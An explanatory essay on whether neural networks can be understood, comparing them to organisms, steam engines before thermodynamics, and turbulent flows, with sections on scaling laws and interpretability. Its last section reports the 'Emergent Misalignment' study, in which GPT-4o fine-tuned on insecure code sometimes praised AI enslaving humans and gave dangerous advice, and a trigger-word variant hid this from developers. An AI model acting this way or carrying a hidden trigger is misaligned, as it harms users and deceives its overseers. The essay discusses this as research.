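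The missing band near the diagonal isn't good evidence either. Unlike points on a grid, the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order or neighbours. Renumbering them would scatter a neat band across the table of weights without changing what the network does. Tucny and colleagues acknowledge that a network's nodes don't generally have positions in this sense, but they think the objection has less force here because the inputs are positions in space. However, that gives an order only to the inputs, not to the neurons in the hidden layers.

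They also argue that looking deeper is unlikely to help, because multiplying tables that look random gives another that looks random. This is true if the tables are independent, but training adjusts all the layers together. For example, one table might randomly rotate a list of a thousand numbers, and another might rotate it back. A histogram of either table's entries is a bell curve centred on zero, yet their product leaves every list unchanged.

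In the addition network, too, the structure became obvious only once the researchers described the weights in terms of dials. Tucny and colleagues have shown that the physics isn't visible in a histogram, though they say theirs is a single example. To find out whether the physics is in the network at all, someone would have to study what the neurons do as position and the thinness of the gas change.

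### Networks as organisms

If a network wasn't designed part by part, an animal may be a better comparison than an engine. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which presents the results of circuit tracing, makes this comparison in its title. Evolution follows simple principles but has produced intricate mechanisms, and the same may be true of training. Biologists can't assume that every part has a purpose, as an engineer can with an engine. They find leftovers, exceptions and organs with several jobs, but they still make progress. For example, William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body in a circuit, before anyone knew what cells were.

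Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a similar view of interpretability, as the study of a natural phenomenon that happens to be artificial. They call it "strange" because natural scientists usually observe something and look for the mathematics behind it, while interpretability researchers start with the exact mathematics and experiment to find out what it means.

The comparison sets sensible expectations, but it may also be too encouraging. Harvey could trace the circulation partly because the heart and blood vessels are physically separate from the tissue around them, and because all mammals have them. Superposition is a reason to doubt that networks separate their functions so cleanly. On the other hand, interpretability researchers have access to networks that biologists would envy. Lazebnik complained that biologists had too readily accepted that living things are too complicated for an engineer's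 methods. In his view, people often call something complex just because they don't yet understand it.

Both the biologist and the engineer assume that there is an explanation a person could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption openly as the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, or do well on cases they weren't trained on. They argue that mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless without this principle.

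One reason to believe the conjecture is that a network can't get new cases right by memory alone. It must use regularities in the world, and a regularity is by definition something people can describe without listing every instance. A table of a pendulum's positions over an hour would be long, but a formula and a starting position give the same information.

But a short description may still be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that compressing a computer file doesn't make it easier to understand, and they acknowledge that networks may sometimes rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about the heavy tail of knowledge needed to recognise objects, the shortest adequate description could run to thousands of pages. The addition network satisfies the principle, but modular addition is simple, and much of what a chatbot does may not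 be.

The principle may hold for some parts of a network and not others. A chatbot may add numbers by a method that can be described on one page, but choose adjectives by a method too complicated to describe that briefly. Researchers would then keep finding real mechanisms without ever explaining the whole network, which is roughly what has happened so far.

During 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted more modest aims. In March it reported that sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal numbers into features, were worse at detecting harmful requests than simple classifiers trained directly on the same numbers, and it gave them a lower priority. In December it announced that it was turning away from the goal of nearly complete reverse-engineering of networks. It would choose projects that could help with a specific AI safety problem and judge them by measurable results.

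Nanda's team was deciding how to spend researchers' time, and a team may give up on a goal that is possible but slow or expensive to reach. But Nanda had found the algorithm in the addition network himself and had good reason to want the approach to scale, so his team's change of course is fairly strong evidence that the methods that worked there don't extend easily to chatbots. It is much weaker evidence that no explanation of a chatbot exists that people could understand.

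## Is deep learning where steam engines were before thermodynamics?

Many people who accept that nobody can yet explain a chatbot aren't alarmed, because they think deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) is where steam engines were before thermodynamics. Steam engines pumped water out of British mines for more than a century before anyone had a theory of heat engines. On this view, useful machines tend to come first and theorists take an interest once the machines matter, so the lack of a theory is normal and temporary.

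### Alchemy, Watt and Carnot

The best-known version of this argument is a reply to a speech. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an old paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains "alchemy" as reliance on more and more tricks that work well but are poorly understood. According to Synced (2017), Rahimi was worried because systems built this way were entering health care and public debate. He wanted society to depend on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge" instead.

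Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the word insulting and wrong. He wrote that inventions have almost always come before their theory, because theorists prefer simple phenomena until a complex one has practical importance. He gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples, and compared Rahimi's complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Researchers had once neglected neural networks for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed, although in practice it often did.

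In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are valuable and said that the problem was one of teaching. Newcomers see whole models working and have no small building blocks to learn from, so he asked for simple experiments and simple theorems, not a theory like Carnot's. Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments. They complained that experimenting had come to mean trying things until something beat a benchmark.

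One of their examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training. It worked extremely well, but they said nobody understood it. They also corrected another example, in which training had failed after a change in how a program rounded numbers. The change had rounded a setting of 0.999 to 1, so the program divided by zero, an ordinary software bug. They stood by two other cases in which adding the same numbers in a different order made training end in a very different result.

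### A century of engines without a theory

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water from a coal mine near Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the vacuum. The engine turned only about half a percent of the coal's energy into work.

Engineers greatly improved early steam engines by measuring them. Around 1770, John Smeaton built a small test engine and ran more than a hundred experiments on it, changing one thing at a time. The engines he designed afterwards did about twice as much work per bushel of coal. Watt, who repaired instruments for the University of Glasgow, studied a model Newcomen engine that kept running out of steam. He found that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold, because the cold spray chilled the metal and the next steam had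 to reheat it. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. His engines needed roughly a quarter of the coal that Newcomen's had.

From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall published monthly figures for how much work each engine did per bushel of coal. Engineers could see whose designs were best and copy them, and over the next few decades they more than doubled average performance with hardly any help from theory.

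Early engine builders did have some science to build on. Torricelli and others had shown in the seventeenth century that the atmosphere has weight and presses on things, and Newcomen's engine depends on this, though historians disagree about how much of that work he knew. This partly supports an objection to LeCun's comparison that VentureBeat quotes from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics of AI. He says engineering of this kind was historically built on natural science, whereas deep learning grew out of a metaphor about the brain. But nobody knew what heat was when Newcomen built his engine, and that seems at least as large a gap as any in the science behind neural networks.

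The history also suggests that LeCun answered a demand Rahimi hadn't made. Smeaton's test engine is a good example of a simple experiment, and Watt could explain in one sentence why Newcomen's engine wasted steam. Someone who wanted more researchers like Watt in machine learning could have made the same arguments as Rahimi.

### What Carnot added

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published his theory of heat engines in 1824. He thought of heat as a fluid that drives an engine by passing from a hot place to a cold one, as water drives a mill by running downhill. This was wrong, because an engine converts some of the heat into work, but his main conclusion survived. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, put it on a sound footing around 1850. In modern form, the largest share of its heat that any engine can turn into work is:

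η = 1 − Tc/Th

Here Th is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and Tc is the temperature at which it gives off the rest, both in kelvin. With a boiler at 450 K (177 °C) and surroundings at 300 K (27 °C), the limit is 1 − 300/450, or one third.

The limit is the same for steam, air, alcohol or anything else in the cylinder. To see why, take an ideal engine that reaches the limit of one third. It can also run backwards, like a refrigerator, using 1 unit of work to draw 2 units of heat from the cold side and deliver 3 to the hot side. Suppose an inventor claims that an engine filled with an exotic vapour turns 40% of its heat into work. It would take 3 units of heat from the hot side, do 1.2 units of work and give 1.8 units of heat to the cold side.

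If 1 unit of that work drives the ideal engine backwards, the hot side gets back exactly the heat it gave up. The two engines together still have 0.2 units of work left over, which can only come from heat in the cold side. A ship with both engines could cross the Atlantic on the warmth of the seawater, using no fuel. The second law of thermodynamics rules this out, and nobody has ever seen it happen. So the inventor's claim must be false, whatever vapour the engine uses.

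Carnot's result is a general principle because it applies even to engines that nobody has invented yet, whereas the Otto formula for petrol engines describes one idealised cycle. Inventors could see from Carnot's result that a better vapour would not raise the limit on efficiency, but a hotter source of heat would. Engineers could also work out how much room for improvement they had. For steam at 373 K and surroundings at 300 K, the limit is about 20%, some forty times the efficiency Newcomen had achieved. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he set out to design a more efficient engine, and in 1897 his engine converted about 26% of its fuel's energy into work.

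### The nearest thing in deep learning

Deep learning's best candidates for general laws are scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size and the amount of data used to train it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its error is usually the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next. A model that always had to guess among seven equally likely pieces would have a loss of about 1.95.

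In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from too few weights and too little data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated the five constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

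Hoffmann's team used its findings to design a larger model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion pieces of training text. The formula gives:

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

Doubling both the weights and the data takes about four times as much computation and lowers the predicted loss only to 1.94. This is useful to know before paying for the computation.

Besiroglu and colleagues checked the original constants. They didn't have Hoffmann's data, so they recovered about 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The original constants fitted these results badly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors when it should have added them. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would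 have required about 600,000 training runs.

The mistake changes Chinchilla's predicted loss only from 1.97 to 1.92, but it matters more for planning. The original constants imply that a developer should use about 70 pieces of text per weight, and the corrected ones imply about 20, which is what Hoffmann's team had used based on its other methods. For a model with 70 billion weights, the correction reduces the recommended amount of text from 4.9 trillion pieces to 1.4 trillion.

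Fixing the constants has not removed all the uncertainty in predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other constants that fit each of four sets of published results at least as well as the standard method's choice. They then used these fits to predict training runs up to 300 times the largest one in the data. Depending on the set, the predictions of how much computation it would take to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Better fitting methods can remove some of this difference, but in an artificial example, the predictions from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

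The form of the equation is in doubt too. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that it fits Hoffmann's data relatively poorly, and that a small neural network trained on the same data does better. Using the network may suit someone who only wants a prediction, but it replaces a readable formula with another neural network. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula with smaller errors than the 2022 one in most comparisons on a separate collection of models.

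| | Carnot's limit | The 2022 scaling formula |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every heat engine | Models of similar design trained on similar text |
| What people must measure | Two temperatures | Five constants, from many training runs |
| Why it holds | It follows from the second law | Nobody has an agreed explanation |
| What it gives | A limit that no engine can beat | An estimate that a better design or better data can beat |

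The scaling formula is closer to the Cornish performance figures, or perhaps to Boyle's law, than to Carnot's theory. Robert Boyle reported in 1662 that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, and physicists took about two centuries to agree on why.

### What a lower loss doesn't tell us

People mostly care about a model's loss as a sign of whether it can translate a contract or find a bug. But the loss averages over every kind of text, so a fall from 1.97 to 1.94 could come from better predictions of text about chemistry or just of punctuation.

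Researchers have tried to find scaling laws for particular tasks, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data and found that performance closely followed a straight-line trend only 39% of the time, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists tasks on which, as models grow, performance jumps suddenly, gets worse, or gets worse and then recovers. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

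*Small-Scale Experiments* reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. This is encouraging because it suggests that the loss summarises something real about a model. But researchers generally have to train a model to a given loss to find out which abilities go with it.

We can infer even less about a model's behavior from its loss. Whether a chatbot flatters its users or helps someone make a weapon depends heavily on the rounds of training after text prediction, and the formula doesn't cover those.

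### Proposals for a physics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect much more than scaling laws. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that a theory is already emerging and propose calling it "learning mechanics". It would start from the rules of training, describe average quantities instead of individual weights, and make predictions that experiments can test. They mention steam engines as a case where technology came first and led to a science that explained far more than engines.

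One of their examples concerns the size of the steps in training. Suppose that the loss near its lowest point is ½sw², where w is a weight's distance from the best value and s measures how sharply the loss curves. Each training step replaces w with:

w − ηsw = (1 − ηs)w

If the step size η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so the weight overshoots zero but ends up closer to it. If s is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and the weight lands further away every time. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which is 20 here. In experiments that train real networks on all the examples at every step, the sharpness typically climbs until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near there. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops climbing, but they can't explain quantitatively why it climbs in realistic networks.

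The theory has also given engineers a practical way to choose the step size for training. The best step size normally changes as a network gets wider, and finding it by trial and error on a huge network takes a lot of compute. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how to rescale the settings so that the best step size stays nearly the same. Developers can then find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

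Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, uses an argument from physics to explain why training rarely gets stuck. A ball rolling over a hilly field may come to rest in a high hollow, where every direction leads up. A network's loss depends on billions of weights, so a hollow would have to slope up in billions of directions at once, which is extremely unlikely unless the loss is already close to its minimum. Researchers once distrusted neural networks because they had no such reason to expect training to work, so this argument supports LeCun's side of the old dispute.

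Ganguli differs a little from Simon and colleagues on how far the theory has got. Ganguli says an explanation has recently emerged for how a language model's error falls with more data. Simon and colleagues write "We still do not know" why error follows these curves, and they say no theory can reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) is also cautious, calling a unified theory incomplete and a treatment of today's largest models an open challenge.

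*Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, is more sceptical. It argues that they make a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. According to the review, the work so far has mostly explained things people already knew. The main exception is the rule for step sizes, and even that could have come from experiments or a much simpler argument. This last point seems a bit harsh, because Watt could probably have found many of Carnot's recommendations by experiment too, and the theory would still have saved him time. The objection about breadth is stronger. Learning mechanics offers no prospect of identifying which algorithm a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues leave that to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, while comparing their own theory to physics.

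### How much the precedent proves

LeCun's list of inventions is selective. It includes radio because radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves before anyone produced them. Nuclear reactors also came after the theory behind them. And some useful inventions have gone without a theory for even longer than aspirin did. Doctors have used general anaesthetics, starting with ether, since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how these drugs cause unconsciousness. The precedent shows that the lack of a theory today doesn't rule one out, but it doesn't show that deep learning will get one.

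We would have a better reason for confidence if networks shared some feature that made a theory of steam engines possible. Carnot needed only the fact that every heat engine takes in heat at one temperature and gives some off at a lower one. Simon and colleagues hope that networks have a comparable common feature, because networks of different designs often develop similar internal representations, but they acknowledge that the degree of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

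*thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay, notes that deep learning reverses the usual order of physics because people already know the lowest-level laws. This should make a theory easier to find, but it also weakens the comparison with steam engines. Clausius and Kelvin succeeded partly because they learned something basic about heat that Carnot had got wrong. Neural network researchers have no comparable mistake to correct in the arithmetic, so they will need a different kind of breakthrough.

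The timing is no more reassuring. Carnot published 112 years after Newcomen's first engine, and correcting his theory took about another 25 years. Research moves faster now, and Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve their list of ten open problems within about a decade. But the technology also spreads faster. Britain had built only about 2,500 steam engines by 1800, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots.

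Even a theory that arrives in time may not address the danger people fear most. With steam, people feared boiler explosions. In April 1865, fifteen years after Clausius's paper, the boilers of the steamboat Sultana blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. In 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts killed 58. By then thermodynamics was a mature science. Engineers could use it to calculate how much energy a boiler held, but not to tell whether a given plate was cracked. Explosions became rare as governments and insurers required inspections and engineers agreed on codes for building boilers, including a national American code that followed the Brockton explosion.

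A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* points out that nearly any large collection of molecules will behave like a gas under the right conditions, but the strength of a piece of metal can depend on details of that piece, such as a crack. A network's average loss seems to be more like the behavior of the gas. A chatbot's tendency to give one user disastrous advice may be more like the strength of the metal, in which case a successful theory of learning could leave it unexplained. Engineers did eventually get a theory of how cracks spread, which Alan Griffith published in 1921, several years after the American boiler code.

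## Is an opaque network like a turbulent flow?

Even with theories of heat and cracking, engineers can't predict each swirl of steam in a boiler, but they don't need to. Some people think most of what we don't know about neural networks is equally harmless. They see a network as hard to follow in detail in the same way as moving air, and people can forecast the weather and fly planes without following the air in detail.

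### Weather, exhaust and a forum thread

The argument comes from a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis (2023) wrote in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* that insiders take it for granted that nobody knows which algorithms a trained model carries out, while the public assumes that a programmer wrote and understands everything ChatGPT does. Ruthenis advised people who campaign for regulation to publicize this lack of understanding.

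The commenter 1a3orn replied that this overstates the problem. 1a3orn argued that people who say they don't understand a forward pass usually mean that they can't reduce a dense causal diagram with a vast number of nodes to a sparse one with a few readable labels. But nobody can do that for the weather, the gas in a rocket's exhaust, the air inside a turbofan (the usual airliner engine) or another person's brain either. People still forecast the weather and engineer rockets and turbofans, and 1a3orn is still comfortable flying on a plane.

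1a3orn also thought that people were overlooking training as a means of control. Engineers control a rocket's exhaust by altering the rocket, since nobody can predictably alter the exhaust after ignition. Similarly, developers can alter a language model in "really pretty predictable ways" while training it, but can't predictably alter a finished one without further training. 1a3orn guessed that ten times as many safety researchers study the insides of models as study how models generalise from their training data, and considered this a huge blind spot.

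Both halves of the rocket comparison are slightly overstated. Many rockets steer by swivelling the nozzle while the engine burns, and people routinely redirect a finished chatbot by changing its instructions. But these corrections make networks look more controllable, so they don't weaken 1a3orn's argument.

The replies in *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* mostly accept the comparison and dispute what follows from it. Ruthenis answered that people have several reasons for feeling comfortable with a technology, and that one reason they accept AI is that they believe someone understands it. Hearing that a network is as chaotic as weather would hardly reassure them. Another commenter replied that "as unpredictable as weather" still implies much more understanding than "no idea".

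Someone else pointed out that people didn't make the weather, and that human brains, though opaque, mostly have sane preferences and no superhuman abilities. A fourth commenter grouped trained networks with plant varieties and most medicines, as artefacts whose makers often can't say why they behave as they do. But a medicine harms only people who take it, as another participant noted, and a smarter-than-human AI might not have such a clear boundary. (Being understood doesn't make a thing safe either. One reply observed that computer viruses belong with bridges and aeroplanes, among the things that people understand.)

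### What engineers know about moving air

The rules of a flow are as well established as the rules of a forward pass. Claude-Louis Navier and George Stokes worked them out in the first half of the nineteenth century by applying Newton's laws to a small parcel of fluid:

mass × acceleration = push from differences in pressure + friction with neighbouring parcels + weight

A second equation requires that fluid is neither created nor destroyed. Difficulty arises because a moving parcel of fluid carries its own motion with it. The equations therefore multiply velocity by itself, and large swirls break up into smaller ones.

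Mathematicians have long been unable to say whether a smooth flow that obeys these equations always stays smooth, and there is a million-dollar prize for the answer. An AI system has now produced what its makers claim is a counterexample. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* calls this and similar results laborious constructions from known pieces that are "ultimately unenlightening". Aircraft designers never needed the answer, which supports 1a3orn's view.

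What they did need was a way to learn about one flow from another. In 1883, Osborne Reynolds ran a thread of dye through water in glass pipes and watched for the point where the thread broke up into swirls. It depended on one combination of quantities, now called the Reynolds number:

Re = density × speed × length / viscosity

Here the length is the pipe's width, and viscosity measures how strongly a fluid resists sliding past itself. In ordinary pipes, turbulence usually starts at a Reynolds number a little above 2,000, whether the pipe carries water, oil or air.

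Suppose engineers want to know the drag on a car that is 4 metres long and travels at 15 metres per second. In ordinary air, its Reynolds number is about 4 million. A quarter-scale model has the same Reynolds number if the wind tunnel blows air four times as fast, at 60 metres per second. The air then swirls around the model in the same pattern. Drag grows with the square of the speed and with the frontal area, so the higher speed makes it 16 times greater and the smaller area makes it 16 times smaller. The drag on the model therefore equals the drag on the car.

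This method has limits, but engineers know when it fails and why. To test a quarter-scale model of a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the tunnel would need wind at 120 metres per second. That is more than a third of the speed of sound, and air at that speed starts to compress noticeably. A quarter-scale airliner would need supersonic wind, so some tunnels use cold, compressed nitrogen instead.

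Engineers can use the drag on a scale model to predict the drag on a full-size car. Similarly, deep learning has a rule for carrying a step size over from a narrow network to a wide one, and scaling laws let developers estimate a large model's loss from small models. But neither provides a small model whose behavior reliably matches a large one's.

### Averages and what they leave out

Engineers could in principle calculate every swirl around the car, but they mostly calculate averages instead. The number of points needed for the full calculation grows roughly as Re^(9/4), which is about 700 trillion for this example, and engineers would have to update all of them many thousands of times.

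Averaging creates its own problem because the equations contain products of velocities. Suppose the wind at some point blows at 8 metres per second half the time and at 12 the other half. Its average speed is 10, and the square of that is 100, but the average of the squares, 64 and 144, is 104. The averaged equations contain the 104, which nobody can calculate from the average speed alone because the extra 4 depends on how much the wind fluctuates.

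Engineers fill this gap with a closure, a formula that estimates the effect of the fluctuations from averaged quantities. One popular closure from the 1970s tracks the energy in the swirls and the rate at which they lose it. Its designers fitted its five constants to measurements of simple flows, so the constants, like the entries in an engine map, don't come from the basic rules. But each constant has a defined role, and engineers have had decades to find out where they fail. The closure works well for many pipes and gentle shapes, and badly where the air separates from a surface, as it does behind a car's steep rear window.

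Some coarse descriptions need hardly any fitting to data. For example, most of a rocket's thrust is the mass of gas it expels per second times the speed of the gas. Each F-1 engine on the Saturn V moon rocket expelled about 2,600 kilograms per second at an effective speed of about 2,600 metres per second, which gives about 6.8 million newtons. We can calculate this without knowing about the individual swirls in the gas.

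1a3orn's examples are not opaque enough to support the argument. Meteorologists have good sparse diagrams for many kinds of weather, though none covers every gust. On a sunny day at the coast, for example, the land warms faster than the sea, the air above the land rises, and cooler air flows in from the water. A diagram of this has only a few nodes with readable labels, yet it lets people reason about a beach they have never visited. A turbofan has a similar diagram, in which a turbine behind the flame drives the fan and the compressor in front of it. People can explain a flow coarsely without knowing its fine detail, but they mostly lack a coarse explanation of a chatbot even though they have every detail of it.

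### Two rods and a doubling error

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its equations fit on a page, and it is a common classroom example of chaos, as the review *Deterministic chaos* explains. A computer can simulate its motion by repeatedly calculating how fast everything is changing and moving the rods forward by a tiny time step. The calculation involves no randomness, yet after a short time nobody can predict where a real double pendulum will be.

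Guest and colleagues count it among the systems that people understand but cannot predict, and they are right in the sense that people know its rules and parts. The German science centre phaeno, which has a chaotic pendulum on display, likewise defines chaotic systems as unpredictable even though they follow known laws.

Chaos makes small errors grow at a steady rate. If an error starts at e₀ and doubles every T seconds, then after t seconds it is:

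e = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

Suppose someone measures the starting angle of a double pendulum to within a thousandth of a degree, and the error doubles every half second. After 8 seconds the error has doubled 16 times, to about 65 degrees, and the prediction is useless. A measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the prediction by only about five seconds, because ten more doublings would bring the error back to the same size. Errors in weather forecasts also keep doubling, but more slowly, and forecasts for particular days are of little use beyond about ten days.

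Averages can survive this. The simplest chaotic process is to take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole part, and repeat. Here are two runs that start a thousandth apart:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Second run | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 | 0.056 | 0.112 |

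By step 8 the first run no longer helps predict the second. But if both runs continue, each has a long-run average of exactly 0.5 and spends half its steps below 0.5. Similarly, we can forecast that next July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the temperature on a given day that month.

People can sometimes be certain about one aspect of a chaotic system's behavior. Take a double pendulum with rods of equal length and equal weights at their ends. The pendulum needs a minimum amount of energy to swing its lower rod over the top. If someone holds both rods in a straight line, less than about 70 degrees from hanging straight down, and lets go, the pendulum has less energy than that, and friction only reduces it. The lower rod will never flip over, even though its path may be impossible to predict. Engineers get this kind of assurance from a conserved quantity,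 and nobody has found one that rules out bad behavior in a chatbot.

Chatbots resemble chaotic systems in one way, and here 1a3orn's comparison works well. Developers usually add some randomness to the choice of words, and a single different word near the start can change the rest of an answer. The wording will differ if a chatbot is asked the same question twice, but the gist usually stays the same.

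Chaos isn't what makes neural networks hard to understand. Weather forecasts fail because forecasters can't measure the air precisely enough, so more precise measurements would improve the forecasts. More precise measurements wouldn't help a developer who can already replay every forward pass of a network.

### Code that people wrote and weights that they didn't

Simulations of complicated physics are opaque too, and philosophers have asked whether learned models are opaque in a new way. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke compare the two in particle physics. Their example of a simulation comes from ATLAS, an experiment at the CERN laboratory. One part of the program simulates particle collisions, and another works out how the resulting particles would affect the detector. A full run may depend on about a million lines of code, or perhaps a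 hundred million once compiled into machine instructions, which is more than any one person will ever read.

Boge and Grünke attribute this opacity to complexity and think physicists overcome much of it. People designed each piece of the program, usually from a physical model. The 250,000 lines specific to the ATLAS simulation come with about 70,000 lines of comments, and physicists regularly test the pieces separately and together. Because physicists knew what each part was for, they could foresee that two parts might generate the same group of particles, and they remove the duplicates.

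A deep network for sorting collisions is also complex. One that Boge and Grünke discuss has five hidden layers of 300 units, which gives about 2.4 trillion paths through those layers. They also see training as a source of opacity, because it adjusts the weights over thousands of passes without a scientist guiding each step, and nobody can reconstruct those steps from the final weights.

This argument puts too much weight on the missing history. Developers can get the complete history by saving the weights after every step, or by repeating the training from the same random start, and still not know how the network sorts collisions. It matters more that nobody needed an idea of what each part would do in order to train the network. The ATLAS physicists turned their ideas into code, so a reader can recover the ideas from the code. Nobody deliberately put ideas into the weights of a learned model,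 though a reader may still find a useful one there, as researchers did with clock arithmetic.

The same network also performed better because people gave up control over its method. Given nearly raw measurements, it beat shallower networks that used quantities physicists had worked out for the purpose, such as the reconstructed masses of particles. Boge and Grünke conclude that with this greater success, physicists lost some insight into how the quantities are related.

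Weather forecasting now involves both kinds of opacity. Since February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a learned model alongside its older, physics-based one. If the older model misses a storm, meteorologists can check how it treats clouds or heat from the sea. The learned model may well forecast the storm better, but it has no part labelled "clouds" for them to check. 1a3orn's comparison likens a network to the storm, but a network is more like a second forecasting model that nobody wrote.

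Boge and Grünke also borrow the philosopher Johannes Lenhard's distinction between insight into an equation and pragmatic understanding of it. Insight is much like de Regt's intelligibility, since it means being able to tell what the solutions are like without solving the equation. Pragmatic understanding means being able to use the equation to control things. 1a3orn is saying that pragmatic understanding is enough for networks, as it is for rocket exhaust. Whether that's true depends on how much control training gives.

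### Four predictions from 2023

1a3orn backed up the claim about training with four predictions, which almost three years of progress have put to the test. (MMLU, in the third one, is a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects.)

| Prediction | Record up to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Every language model that is good at chess has a lot of chess in its training data | No known exception, though companies rarely publish their data |
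| The first good agents will have trained on agent-like data, and will be best where that data is best | Holds so far: coding agents led the way, and developers trained them on many programming tasks that a computer can check |
| With enough data, people could build a very effective agent that does badly on MMLU compared with GPT-4 | Nobody has clearly done it, and the leading agents beat GPT-4 on the exam too |
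| Even when interpretability is 20 times better, people will still usually add new behaviour by training | People do still rely on training, but interpretability has probably not improved that much |

The third prediction has partial support. Devstral, a small model for coding agents that Mistral released in 2025, repaired software much better than GPT-4 had. The general model it was built on scored about 81% on MMLU, which is lower than GPT-4's 86% but not bad.

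This is a decent record, though the predictions were fairly safe. The chess prediction was also only that a model needs the data, and it didn't cover what the model would do with it. In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight had several language models play a weak chess program. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an old OpenAI model, won every game, while newer and generally more capable models lost nearly all of theirs. Dynomight later got much better play out of a newer model by changing the prompt and giving it examples, so the model already had some of the skill. Nobody seems to have predicted these results from the training data.

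All four predictions are also about abilities or methods. Developers who train a model on more programming tasks can expect it to program better. But people who worry about networks usually want to know how a model will behave in situations unlike those it was trained on.

### Insecure code and a taste for tyranny

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published "Emergent Misalignment", which reports an experiment in which training had considerable unintended effects as well as the intended one. They took GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, and trained it further on 6,000 short examples. In each, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. The examples contain no politics, violence or talk about AI.

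As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, but it also changed in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans. It told a bored user to experiment with old medicines, and chose Nazi leaders as guests for an imaginary dinner party. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

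Training on 6,000 examples of secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example said they needed it for a class on computer security. So the change depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not on the code alone. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain trigger word. The resulting model gave the bad answers almost exclusively when the trigger was present, so a developer who didn't know about the trigger would have seen almost no bad behavior.

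*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, whose weights are public. The effect therefore occurs in more than one company's models, though it varies a lot between models.

Betley's colleague Owain Evans said that before publication they had asked safety researchers to rate how surprising each result on a long list of possible results would be. The researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. This is fairly direct evidence against 1a3orn's claim that developers can predictably alter a model in training, because experts hadn't foreseen the side effects, even though developers could predict the change they were aiming for.

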